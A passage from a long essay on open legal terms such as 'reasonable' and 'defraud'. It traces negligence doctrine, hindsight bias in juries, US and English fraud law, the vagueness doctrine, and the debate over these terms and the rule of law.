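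The doctrine applies only if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, Hand thought a federal statute about ships' radios was irrelevant because it dealt with transmitters, which crews needed to call for help. The tugs had lacked receivers for weather reports.

Violating a safety statute can establish negligence, but complying with one usually does not rule it out. A driver who obeys the speed limit by doing 50 in thick fog may still be negligent, because courts usually treat a statute as the minimum unless the legislature has decided otherwise. This makes negligence per se attractive to a legislature that is sure about only some precautions, since it can require those and leave the rest to the standard of reasonable care.

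### What people do with the word

All of this assumes that ordinary people can judge, after an accident, what someone should have done before it. There is good reason to think hindsight biases them. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave 76 people evidence about a city that could take precautions against a flood. Some decided in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, whether the city should take them. Others learned that the city had not taken them and that a flood had followed, and decided, as if at a trial, whether it had been negligent. Of the people deciding in advance, 24 per cent thought the precautions worthwhile, but 57 per cent of those looking back thought the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

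The groups were small, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large. In Hand's formula, people who know the flood happened overestimate P. A jury that has seen the customer's plaster cast may think the risk from the café's steps was obvious, even if it was really 1 in 4,000. Defendants would then pay damages for not taking precautions that weren't worth taking. But many injured people never sue, so the overall pressure on companies could still be too weak.

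Judges can sometimes correct for it. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), one of the most severe frosts ever known forced water out of a company's fire plug, and a jury made the company pay for the damage to a house. On appeal, the householder's lawyer argued that "a scientific man could have foreseen it". The judges set the verdict aside because the company had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead prudent people to expect.

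Researchers have also studied what people mean by "reasonable," which could be what people normally do or what they ideally would do. Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar, predicted that it was a mixture of the two. In 2018 he asked more than two hundred people thirteen legally relevant questions, such as how many weeks late a building project might be. The amounts they called reasonable fell between those they thought average and those they thought ideal. This fits rather well with Hand's treatment of custom. If ordinary people think "reasonable" means somewhat better than normal, a jury will give weight to what an industry usually does without treating it as decisive.

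People can share this pattern and still disagree about the amounts. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put Tobia's questions and twelve new ones to 500 people, mainly to compare their answers with those of AI models. About half the participants were asked for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. The median answer for the share of profits that a car manufacturer should reasonably spend on additional safety features was 15 per cent, but at least half the answers differed from it by at least five percentage points. For other questions, such as the reasonable number of data breaches for a technology company in a year, at least half the participants gave the same number.

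These surveys were not much like a trial. Participants answered all the questions in under seven minutes on average, without hearing evidence, arguments or one another's views, and few of the questions concerned injuries. Jurors also have an easier task than naming the right percentage, because they only have to decide whether a particular defendant did too little. Still, the disagreement over safety spending gives reason to doubt that "reasonable" has one obvious meaning. Tindal's confidence in juries was probably more justified in a case about a haystack than it would be in one about a car company's safety budget.

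### What the courts had to work with

The method worked well for haystacks because jurors could draw on their own experience. Rural people in 1837 knew that badly stacked hay catches fire, and they didn't need an expert to tell them that a man who had been warned for five weeks should have listened. The waterworks case involved a frost outside anyone's experience. The judges measured the company's care by the frosts people had already lived through, so the householder bore the loss.

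Claimants also need to be able to find out what the defendant did. Menlove's neighbours could see his stack, but Donoghue could not see inside Stevenson's factory, and Lord Macmillan insisted that she would have to prove Stevenson had been careless, without any presumption in her favour. She claimed that he left his bottles where snails could reach them and that snail trails were often visible there. No court tested this, because the Lords ruled only on whether she would have a case if her story were true, and the parties settled before trial.

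Settlements like hers are one reason the law of negligence grew so slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take years or even decades. A settlement may compensate someone, but it sets no precedent, so courts need many accidents to produce a few useful rulings. They took ninety years to get from the broken carriage case to the snail case. The earliest decision on an unattended vessel that Hand discussed dates from 1843, and 104 years later he still could not find a general rule about when someone has to stay aboard.

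## How courts and legislatures have shaped fraud

Judges developed most of the law of negligence on their own. Courts and legislatures have taken turns shaping the law of fraud, because legislatures made fraud a crime by statute and sometimes objected to how judges interpreted the word.

English judges avoided defining fraud long before those statutes existed. For centuries England had separate courts of equity, which offered remedies that the ordinary courts did not, such as cancelling a deed obtained by trickery. Lord Hardwicke, who presided over the main one as Lord Chancellor from 1737 to 1756, later explained their reluctance in a letter to the Scottish judge Lord Kames. He thought that if a court of equity ever laid down exactly how far it would go against fraud, people would keep inventing schemes that fell just outside the definition, much as Enron later did with the 3 per cent test.

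Even without a definition of fraud, equity judges considered their discretion limited. Lord Redesdale, a Lord Chancellor of Ireland, said that they decided new cases on the principles of earlier ones and had no more discretion than other judges. Still, leaving fraud undefined is easier to defend in a civil case, where the loser may have to give back land, than in a criminal case, where the defendant may go to prison.

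### "Any scheme or artifice to defraud"

In 1872 the US Congress revised the postal laws and made it a crime to use the mail for "any scheme or artifice to defraud", but it did not define the phrase. According to the US Supreme Court in *McNally v. United States* (1987), the revision's sponsor had complained of "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" who wrote from the big cities to cheat country people. His example was a swindle in which greedy customers ordered counterfeit banknotes by post and never received them. In 1889 Congress added wording about schemes of the day, including sales of counterfeit money under names such as "green cigars". The addition probably changed little, because the general words already covered these schemes, and in 1948 Congress removed some of it as surplus.

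The Supreme Court first interpreted the phrase in *Durland v. United States* (1896). The defendant had used the mail to sell bonds that he did not intend to honour. He argued that the crime of false pretences required a lie about an existing fact, and that he had only made a promise about the future. If Congress had defined fraud in 1872 by copying the law of false pretences, he would have had a good defence. The Court held that the statute covered false promises too. Congress evidently agreed, because in 1909 it added a second phrase about obtaining "money or property" by false "pretenses, representations, or promises".

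This is how courts and legislatures should divide the work. A court dealt with a swindle that the older definition would have missed, and the legislature then wrote the court's answer into a statute that anyone could read.

Lower courts later read "fraud" much more broadly. As the Congressional Research Service's *Public Corruption and the Limits of Federal Fraud Statutes* explains, they held that a corrupt official defrauded citizens of an "intangible right" to his honest services, whether or not they lost any money. Some courts also recognised rights to privacy and honest elections. Two candidates in St. Louis, for example, committed mail fraud by registering invented voters and posting absentee ballots for them. By 1987 prosecutors had used the theory against judges, governors and members of Congress, and every federal appeals court to address it had accepted it, although Congress had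 never voted on it.

In *McNally*, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that people commit mail fraud if they deprive citizens only of honest government. In the 1970s Howard Hunt, the chairman of Kentucky's Democratic Party, chose the agency that arranged the state's workers' compensation insurance, and in return the agency shared its commissions with firms he named. About $200,000 went to a firm that Hunt controlled with James Gray, a senior state official, and that Charles McNally owned in name only. The jury did not have to find that Kentucky had paid more for its insurance, so the Court had to decide whether the theory was valid. By seven votes to two, it held that the statute protected only money and property. The majority said that when a criminal statute has two reasonable readings, a court should choose the harsher one only if Congress has clearly required it, and that Congress would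 have to "speak more clearly than it has" if it wanted to go further.

After the 1909 amendment, the statute banned schemes "to defraud, or" to obtain money or property by lying, and the word "or" suggests two separate crimes. The majority admitted that this reading was arguable, but thought Congress had added the second phrase only to confirm that false promises counted, not to extend fraud beyond property. Congress had added those words to endorse a broad decision, yet 78 years later they helped the Court justify a narrow one. When a legislature writes one court decision into a statute, it can accidentally make the decisions it leaves out look less secure.

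Justice Stevens, dissenting, asked whether Congress could have wanted to keep petty swindles out of the mail but not election fraud. He also pointed out that the Court read the same word more broadly in a neighbouring statute, under which people can conspire "to defraud the United States" by obstructing the government without taking its money. Stevens probably read the word more accurately, but the majority had the stronger argument about who should decide. Letting federal prosecutors set standards of good government for state officials is a large step, and Congress had never clearly taken it.

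Hunt had already pleaded guilty to mail and tax fraud and received a three-year sentence, while Gray and McNally went to trial and eventually had their convictions reversed.

### One sentence from Congress

Congress responded in 1988 with what lawyers call an override, a statute that replaces a court's reading of an earlier one. It was one sentence long and provided that a scheme to defraud includes one "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services", as quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Weyhrauch v. United States* brief. Fraud was no longer limited to property. But Congress did not explain what honest services were or who owed them to whom, so an employee who emailed in sick to watch a baseball game might not have known whether he had committed a federal crime.

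In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, argued that this statutory language was unconstitutionally vague. Prosecutors had said he deprived Enron's shareholders of his honest services by misrepresenting the company's finances. The Supreme Court conceded that his argument "has force", as the law firm Proskauer reported, but it did not strike the language down. It instead limited honest services fraud to bribes and kickbacks, which had been the core of the cases before *McNally*, and nobody had accused Skilling of taking either.

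Justice Scalia and two colleagues would have held the provision void. Scalia called the narrowing "judicial legislation", according to Bloomberg Law, and he was right that the text does not mention bribes. But striking it down would have let bribe-takers off until Congress wrote a better law. The Court kept the part of the crime that people could have foreseen, since an official who sells his vote can hardly claim he had no warning.

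The Supreme Court's 2010 reading of the honest-services statute left out officials who secretly act in their own interests without taking a bribe. JURIST's *Supreme Court limits scope of 'honest service' doctrine in Enron, Conrad Black* (2010) reported that the Court returned the case of Bruce Weyhrauch, an Alaska legislator, to a lower court. Prosecutors said he had asked an oil services company for legal work and concealed this from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* describes bills to bring such conduct back within the statute, but Congress did not pass them. Common Dreams' *Roberts' Supreme Court Has Made Prosecuting Corrupt Politicians Nearly Impossible* reports that Leo Wise, a former federal prosecutor, argued in October 2026 that congressional replies like the one to *McNally* have become rare. If so, a court that narrows a statute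 and invites Congress to widen it again may in practice be making the final decision, though Congress's silence doesn't prove that it agrees.

### Property, information and paint

Prosecutors who could not rely on honest services had a reason to argue for a broader definition of property. From 1991 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that people have a property right to control their own assets. On this theory, someone committed fraud if he hid information that would have helped his victim decide how to spend money. Prosecutors used the theory against Louis Ciminelli, a builder whom they accused of helping to rig New York's process for awarding development contracts. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) the Supreme Court held that useful economic information is not a traditional form of property. Mondaq's *'Lopez' And 'Kousisis'* notes that the Second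 Circuit cited no authority for the theory when it first adopted it.

On the same day, the Court decided *Percoco v. United States*, which concerned honest-services fraud. Jenner & Block's *The US Supreme Court Leads the Way* describes an eight-month gap in Joseph Percoco's time as a top aide to New York's governor. Prosecutors said he had taken money to use his influence during that gap. The Court overturned his conviction because the jury instructions were too vague about when an influential private citizen owes honest services to the public.

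After so many narrow readings of fraud, Stamatios Kousisis had reason to hope for another. He managed projects for a company that won contracts to paint a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania required bidders to give some of the work to a disadvantaged business, so he promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one. But that business only passed invoices along and added a small fee. The company painted well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court had to decide whether people commit fraud when they trick someone into a deal but deliver something worth the price. At least four appeals courts had allowed such convictions and at least five had not, so the same lie could be a federal crime in Philadelphia but not in New York.

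The Court held that Kousisis had committed fraud, because the statute requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception and does not mention loss. Kousisis had argued that fraud always required financial loss and that, under the presumption from *Morissette*, Congress uses an established legal term in its established sense. The Court replied that the presumption applies only if the old courts had settled the point, and they hadn't. They usually required financial loss when a victim sued for damages, but not when he wanted to cancel a contract or when the state prosecuted. In an 1840 Maine case, a man who traded away his horse by lying that it was a horse called the Charley was found guilty, even though he insisted that his own horse was just as good.

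Borrowing an old legal term therefore gives a legislature less certainty than it might expect. Courts had decided fraud cases for centuries, but they had answered this question in different ways.

The requirement that a lie be material is now the main thing that keeps ordinary exaggeration from being a federal crime. A lie is material, roughly, if a reasonable person would think it important when deciding whether to go ahead with the deal. The government suggested a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain, but the Court did not choose between the two. Justice Gorsuch warned that the majority's approach could turn prosecutors and courts into "morality police" who punish harmless lies, as Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. The dispute has thus shifted from loss to materiality, a term that also appears in some AI statutes' bans on false statements.

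Lower courts are still working out the consequences:

- **Sam Bankman-Fried.** The Second Circuit applied *Kousisis* in 2026 when it upheld the convictions of the founder of a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. Mondaq's *What United States v. Bankman-Fried Means For Health Care Fraud Defense* concludes that defendants can no longer rely on having intended no loss.
- **The FIFA cases.** A trial judge threw out convictions for bribing football officials because of *Ciminelli* and *Percoco*. The Second Circuit restored them in 2025, and in December the government asked to drop the charges anyway.
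- **A tax shelter in Texas.** According to Law360's *Wire Fraud Ruling May Upend White Collar Enforcement*, a federal court dismissed wire fraud charges over an alleged $1 billion scheme. Lawyers think the ruling could affect other cases in which a specialised statute covers the same conduct.
- **Michael Madigan.** In July 2026 the former speaker of the Illinois House asked the Supreme Court to review his bribery and wire fraud convictions, which he says rest on "novel" theories, as Law360's *Madigan Asks Supreme Court To Review His Bribery Verdict* reports.

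### Dishonesty in England

The UK Parliament defined more of the crime. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by making a false representation, by failing to disclose information when legally required to, or by abusing a position in which they should protect someone's financial interests. The person must also act dishonestly and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. Parliament did not define dishonesty.

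Parliament first put the word "dishonestly" into the law of theft in 1968, in place of "fraudulently". The expert committee that recommended the change thought "fraudulently" had become a technical term, whereas ordinary people could recognise dishonesty. Parliament defined neither word, but the change moved a good deal of power from judges to juries, because judges had decided whether a defendant's state of mind was fraudulent but left juries to decide whether it was dishonest.

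In *R v Ghosh* (1982), which concerned a surgeon who had claimed fees he was not owed, the Court of Appeal told juries to ask whether the defendant's conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary reasonable and honest people and, if so, whether he realised that they would think so. Juries could convict only if the answer to both questions was yes.

The UK Supreme Court rejected the second question in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, had won about £7.7 million at a London casino. He got the croupier to rotate certain cards, supposedly for luck, so that he could later recognise them by tiny differences on their backs. The casino refused to pay, and he sued. The trial judge accepted that Ivey did not consider this cheating but held that it was, and the Supreme Court agreed. It went on to say that in criminal cases too, a jury should first establish what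 the defendant knew or believed about the facts, and then judge his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Whether the defendant realised that his conduct fell short of those standards would no longer matter.

An older theft case shows the difference. A bookmaker overpaid a Mr Gilks by about £100 by mistake, and Gilks noticed but kept the money. He said it would be wrong to do this to a grocer but acceptable to do it to a bookmaker. If the jury thinks that ordinary decent people would disagree with him, the verdict depends on what was in his mind.

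| What Gilks believed | Under *Ghosh* | Under *Ivey* |
|---|---|---|
| The bookmaker had paid him the right amount | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| He had received too much, but most people would think it fine to keep it | Not guilty | Guilty |
| He had received too much, and most people would disapprove, but they were wrong | Guilty | Guilty |

Only the middle row changes. The Supreme Court's main objection to *Ghosh* was that the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better his chance of acquittal. The judges in *Ghosh* had worried about convicting a visitor from a country with free public transport who gets off a London bus without paying. Either test protects him, because he is mistaken about the facts, like Gilks in the first row.

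*Ivey* was a civil case, and the Supreme Court had already decided it before discussing dishonesty. Under the usual rules of precedent, that discussion was not binding and *Ghosh* was still the law. In *Booth & Anor v R* (2020), usually known as *Barton and Booth*, five Court of Appeal judges held that they had to follow it anyway, because the Supreme Court had unanimously directed courts to abandon *Ghosh*. Parliament thus never voted on abandoning a test that judges had used for 35 years. It had passed the Fraud Act while *Ghosh* was the law, so one could argue that it chose the word "dishonestly" with the *Ghosh* test in mind.

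The law firm Bindmans' *R v Barton & Booth* (2021) objects that courts can now convict people who may not be fully to blame. This is a fair worry about anyone who honestly misjudges what others would accept, perhaps because everyone at his bank did the same thing, but it is less troubling for David Barton himself. He ran a luxury care home and sold a Rolls-Royce to a wealthy resident in her eighties for £500,000, about four times its value. *Ghosh* was still the law throughout the almost twenty years in which he committed his crimes, but it is hard to believe he thought ordinary people would approve.

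### What the open words caught, and whom

The clearest argument for leaving "defraud" undefined is that a sensible definition, such as one requiring deception, would have missed some kinds of cheating. In the 1970s, film pirates in England bribed cinema projectionists to lend them reels overnight so they could copy them. They deceived nobody, but in *R v Scott* (1975) the House of Lords held that people can defraud others simply by dishonestly depriving them of something that is theirs.

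The more precise part of the American mail fraud statute, its restriction to the mail, went out of date first, so Congress passed a separate wire fraud statute in 1952 to cover fraud by telephone or radio. The new statute reused the phrase "scheme or artifice to defraud" without defining it, and prosecutors could later apply the same words to a cryptocurrency exchange.

Defendants suffered because they could not tell how broadly courts would interpret "fraud." For 32 years, defendants in New York risked prison under the right-to-control theory before the Supreme Court said that it had never been a valid basis for a fraud conviction. Few of them probably thought they were behaving well, and Kousisis had filed false certificates to hide what he was doing. But he could not have looked up whether he had only broken a contract or had committed a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors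 also gain from the uncertainty, because a defendant who faces a doubtful charge may plead guilty, as Hunt did, before any higher court considers whether the charge is valid.

American legislatures have had to amend fraud law more than negligence law. They have changed negligence law too, for example by letting careless victims recover part of their losses, but they have seldom needed to explain what "reasonable care" means. This is partly because fraud is a crime. A criminal court should give the defendant the benefit of a real doubt about what a statute covers, so if the statute is too narrow, the legislature has to extend it. In negligence, by contrast, the House of Lords could widen the old categories itself for May Donoghue when it found them too narrow.

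That can't be the whole explanation, because English judges introduced one test of criminal dishonesty and then replaced it without any help from Parliament. They had an easier question to answer, because jurors can use their own sense of decency to decide whether Gilks behaved dishonestly, but not whether a federal statute protects good government, useful information or only property. Congress used the word "defraud" without settling that question, which caused most of the trouble from *McNally* to *Ciminelli*.

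Parliament decided in the Fraud Act that only gains and losses of money or other property count, and it left the jury to judge the defendant's honesty. An intention to make a gain is enough, so Kousisis could not have avoided conviction in England by showing that Pennsylvania's bridge was painted well.

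## What open terms cost the rule of law, and the replies

Stamatios Kousisis could not have looked up whether his paint contract made him a criminal. Even someone who thinks he behaved badly can count this against the law. Philosophers would say that the law fell short of the ideal of the rule of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), this ideal requires people in authority to act within established public norms instead of deciding each case as they please.

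The economist Friedrich Hayek gave an especially strict account of the rule of law in 1944. He wanted governments to act only under rules announced beforehand, so that people could foresee how officials would use force and plan their lives accordingly. Lon Fuller, who imagined the truck in the park, listed eight qualities that laws should have, including being public, clear, stable and prospective. He thought that judging people by secret or retrospective laws showed indifference to their ability to govern themselves. Joseph Raz argued that the rule of law makes laws better at guiding behaviour, whatever their aims, just as sharpness makes a knife better at cutting whether its owner is a surgeon or a murderer.

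### Guidance without a number

A duty of reasonable care seems to do this job badly. Hayek thought one could write a history of the decline of the rule of law by tracing the spread of such vague formulas.

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, replies that standards do guide people, by directing how they reason. His main example is an Ohio law against driving faster than is reasonable, which came before a court in 1917. A driver knows she has to consider the traffic, the width of the road and the children coming out of school, even though the law sets no numerical limit. Waldron thinks this respects her intelligence as much as a numerical limit would, though in a different way. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Deliberation*, also sees value in making people deliberate, but accepts that standards can make it harder to predict what the law allows.

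This is a good answer for the driver, but it doesn't help someone who deliberates carefully and reaches a conclusion the judge rejects. Waldron later addressed this problem in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016), where he argues that words like "reasonable" work best where there is good reason to expect people's judgments to match officials', and worst where there is good reason not to. Most drivers and judges have driven in fog. They have much less shared experience of how a car company should set its safety budget, and the survey answers on that question varied widely. A conscientious manufacturer could think about it for months and still not know what a jury would expect.

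Timothy Endicott goes further and denies that vagueness is necessarily a failing. He discusses a British statute on raves, which applies when loud music at night is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. If a million organisers were prosecuted, each for a rave very slightly quieter than the one before, the first would be plainly guilty and the last plainly not guilty. Somewhere in between, a court would have to convict one organiser and acquit the next, though nobody could hear any difference between their raves.

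Parliament could have avoided this by setting a decibel limit, measured at a fixed distance over a fixed time. But the limit would catch some concerts that bother nobody and miss some that keep a village awake. Endicott considers this arbitrary too, because the outcome no longer follows the law's purpose.

Some vague words also have no precise substitute. The European Convention on Human Rights promises a criminal trial "within a reasonable time". A government could replace this with a number of days, though a number suited to shoplifting would be useless for stock market fraud. But it could not replace the Convention's ban on torture with a list of banned methods, since interrogators could always invent one that wasn't on the list. Endicott concludes that every legal system has vague laws, so the rule of law would make no sense as an ideal if it required complete precision. He seems right,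 but this doesn't excuse a legislature that writes "reasonable" where a number would have worked.

### Learning the law from the verdict

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained in 1792 that judges make law for people the way a man makes law for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something he dislikes and then beating it.

Legislatures usually avoid applying new law to past events. When they change the law, courts presume that they meant the change to apply only to the future, which is why the woman in *Landgraf* could not claim damages. But when a court settles what a law means, it normally applies the answer to the case in front of it, which concerns something that has already happened.

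English judges did this in the criminal case *R v R* (1991). Lawyers had long accepted a statement by the judge Matthew Hale, published in 1736, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because she had permanently consented by marrying him. The defendant had forced his way into his wife's parents' home three weeks after she left him, and tried to rape her. The House of Lords held that Hale's rule was no longer the law, reasoning that the common law can evolve and that marriage had become a partnership of equals.

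Another husband, S.W., had raped his wife thirteen months before the Lords ruled. He argued that his conviction breached the European Convention's ban on punishing acts that were not crimes when they were committed. In *Case of S.W. v. The United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint. It held that judges may clarify criminal law case by case, provided that each development is "consistent with the essence of the offence and could reasonably be foreseen". English courts had been making exceptions to the husband's immunity since 1949, starting with wives who had a court order. In July 1990 a judge extended the exceptions to a wife who had left and made her refusal clear. The European Court concluded from these cases that the end of the immunity was reasonably foreseeable.

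The end of the immunity was less obvious than that. The day before S.W.'s attack, the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, finished a paper that proposed abolishing the immunity but described it as generally accepted law. Over the next four months, one trial judge held that the immunity no longer existed, and two others held, with regret, that it still did. In a separate opinion in *C.R. v. the United Kingdom*, the complaint brought by the defendant in *R v R*, Liddy called the Lords' ruling "a fundamental change of the law".

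The European Court also gave a better reason. Rape is so plainly debasing that nobody could call S.W.'s conviction arbitrary. A man doesn't need legal advice to know that forcing himself on his wife is wrong.

This reasoning won't help with most technical decisions. Suppose an engineer chooses one of two defensible safety tests, and a court later decides that a reasonable engineer would have chosen the other. She did nothing that everyone would recognise as wrong, and she learned only from the verdict what the law required. This is easier to accept in negligence law than in criminal law because her employer or its insurer pays damages and nobody goes to prison.

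### Arrested for "prowling by auto"

Open wording also gives power to whoever applies it first, who in criminal law is often a police officer. Officers in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested Margaret Papachristou and three friends who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". The two women were white and the two men were Black, though the officers denied that race had influenced them. The city's vagrancy ordinance also covered "common night walkers", people strolling without a lawful purpose, and men who could work but lived on their wives' earnings.

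In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Jacksonville's vagrancy ordinance under the vagueness doctrine because it gave ordinary people no fair notice of what it prohibited and left the police with "almost unfettered discretion". Police discretion can be a serious problem even when the lack of notice is a fairly small one. A Chicago ordinance let officers order a group to move on if its members were standing around "with no apparent purpose" and the officers reasonably believed that one of them was a gang member. Anyone given this order knew what to do next, but the officers decided who had an apparent purpose. The police issued more than 89,000 orders and made more than 42,000 arrests in three years. The Supreme Court struck down this ordinance too, in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999).

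The doctrine permits some words that call for judgment. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a statute that required at least fifteen years in prison for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Congress had defined these to include crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under the Supreme Court's precedents, a judge had to imagine an ordinary case of that crime and estimate its risk, rather than consider how dangerous Johnson had actually been. The Court had tried to explain how to do this in four earlier cases. In *Johnson*, it abandoned that effort and held the clause void.

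Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, said he did not doubt the many laws that ask whether a person's real conduct created a "substantial risk". This distinction matters for negligence, because a jury that applies the standard of reasonable care also judges something that really happened, such as leaving a barge unattended, even if it may find it hard to say how risky that was.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar definition of a "crime of violence", which the government had used to try to deport a permanent resident with two burglary convictions. Deportation is formally a civil matter, and the government argued that civil laws can be vaguer than criminal ones. Four of the five justices in the majority thought deportation was too severe a penalty for a looser vagueness test. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, questioned whether civil laws should get a looser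 test at all, since they can impose ruinous penalties or take away someone's livelihood.

The looser test comes from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to buy a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside sold pipes and "roach clips", small clips for holding the end of a joint, and it argued that the wording was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and gave several reasons for allowing economic regulation to be less precise:

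- Such regulation often has a narrow subject, and businesses that plan carefully can be expected to read it.
- A business can often ask officials what a provision means before it acts.
- Civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones if the court gets the meaning wrong. Flipside faced fines of $10 to $500 for each day of violation.
- If a law punishes only people who know what they are doing, it is less likely to trap the innocent. A shop that markets a pipe for smoking marijuana presumably knows that it is doing so.

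The Court reserved its strictest review for vague laws that might discourage people from using constitutional rights such as free speech. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories blunt. *Dimaya* supports this criticism, because most people would rather pay a small criminal fine than be deported under a civil order.

### Too much care or too little

Unclear laws can also change how carefully people behave, even if courts never punish anyone unfairly. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a company to take either too much care or too little. In a simple version of their model, a company chooses the level of care x that minimizes

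c(x) + p(x)·H(x)

where c is the cost of its precautions, H is the harm it can expect to cause, and p is the chance that a court makes it pay for that harm.

Suppose a company can take low, medium or high precautions. Medium is best for society because it gives the lowest combined cost of precautions and harm. If the law clearly requires medium precautions, a company that takes them never has to pay for the harm. If the law is slightly unclear, the chance of having to pay is 95 per cent with low precautions, 50 per cent with medium and 5 per cent with high. If the law is very unclear, the chances are 50, 40 and 30 per cent.

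| Precautions | Their cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Company's cost, clear law | Company's cost, slightly unclear law | Company's cost, very unclear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 | **$50,000** |
| Medium | $40,000 | $40,000 | **$80,000** | **$40,000** | $60,000 | $56,000 |
| High | $55,000 | $30,000 | $85,000 | $55,000 | **$56,500** | $64,000 |

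Under the slightly unclear law, the company chooses high precautions. Moving from medium to high costs $15,000 and prevents only $10,000 of harm, but it almost removes the risk of paying damages. Under the very unclear law, the company takes no precautions, because extra care has little effect on the verdict and it has an even chance of escaping liability anyway.

If precedents make a standard clearer over time, then under the model companies may take too little care at first and too much later, before settling near the right level. Juries' hindsight bias could reduce the early lack of care by making careless companies more likely to pay damages. Still, a legislature that adopts a new standard for a very dangerous activity should worry about the early years, when the standard is least clear.

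People in companies don't always calculate like this. In a 2009 study, Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman asked people about breaking the law in hypothetical situations. Respondents said they were more willing to do so when they were unsure what the law meant than when they were unsure whether anyone would enforce it. Vague wording apparently makes it easier to believe that what you want to do is allowed. These are survey answers, so they are weak evidence about what a company with a legal department would do.

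In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Posner expects people to overcomply when authorities punish them for being disloyal or unreasonable rather than for specific acts, because they copy whatever they imagine the authorities want. He borrows an example from the Soviet Union, where motorcyclists started wearing helmets imported from the West. The government never banned the helmets, but its newspapers mocked people who wore them, and by the early 1960s riders wore them only at night. Posner expects American courts to have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A company that fears a negligence suit might, for instance, spend money on thick binders of safety policies to impress a jury and neglect cheaper precautions that work.

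### Judges nobody elected

When judges decide what "fraud" or "reasonable" covers, they make policy, and voters can't remove English or federal American judges for making it badly. *R v R* is an uncomfortable example for people who like its result because, as S.W. pointed out in his own case, Parliament had already considered a husband's immunity from prosecution for raping his wife. In 1976 supporters of abolition withdrew an amendment after a minister advised them to wait for an expert committee. In 1984 the committee recommended keeping the immunity, with one more exception. Parliament amended the relevant statute in 1988 and again left the immunity in place.

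Lord Lane, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v R*, asked whether the judges should leave the matter to Parliament. He decided that they should act, because they were removing a common-law fiction rather than creating a new crime. This is partly persuasive, since courts had kept the fiction alive. But the statute defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, and the two reluctant trial judges thought this word preserved the husband's immunity. The higher courts treated the word as adding nothing, and Parliament deleted it in 1994.

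Defenders of judge-made law reply that a legislature can always override a court, as Congress did when it restored honest services fraud in 1988. This reply is reasonable when the court has interpreted a statute and the legislature has the time and votes to respond. It fails when the court has struck down a law under the constitution, because an ordinary statute can't reverse that decision. It is also weaker if overrides have become as rare as Leo Wise suggests.

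Judges also normally have to publish reasons that address the losing side's arguments, and a higher court can reject those reasons. A legislator can vote for a bill to please a donor without explaining the vote. This defence is much stronger for decisions about the duty of care than for decisions about breach, which American juries usually make without giving reasons.

The power is at least spread widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common law as the gradual work of many people, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. Hayek himself came to admire this process, which Bentham had called the rule of "Judge & Co". By 1973 Hayek thought principles that emerge from a long series of judicial decisions could be more reasonable than rules a legislature deliberately imposes.

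### What people get in return

Open terms can also serve the values that critics accuse them of harming, including equality. A 55 mph limit treats two drivers doing 50 the same, even if one is on an empty road in sunshine and the other is in thick fog beside a school. A standard lets a court take more of the relevant differences into account, but less consistently, because two juries may disagree about the same driver. Ancient Greek writers saw this tradeoff and accepted that judges would have to depart from general laws in some difficult cases, but wanted them to do so as little as possible.

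Open terms also protect people who would be harmed if someone else found a loophole. Fair notice matters much more to a person who wants to obey the law than to one who only wants to know how close to fraud he can safely go. But a legislature can't write separate laws for them, and a vague law that deters people from edging toward fraud will sometimes frighten people who are trying to obey it.

Finally, an open term gives people more to say in their own defence. A driver charged with doing 60 in a 55 mph zone can question the radar gun, but it won't help her to tell the judge that the road was empty and dry. If she is charged with driving at an unreasonable speed, the road conditions may be her whole defence. Waldron has argued that applying a law to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view and the court should listen to it.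 People who can afford a good lawyer benefit most from such a hearing.

### When the costs are tolerable

How much harm an open term does depends heavily on what happens to someone who misjudges its meaning. Making him pay for a loss he really caused can be justified because the victim would otherwise have borne it, but that argument doesn't justify sending him to prison. Legislatures should therefore be more willing to use open terms in civil laws than in criminal ones, though Gorsuch's warning applies to civil penalties large enough to close a business.

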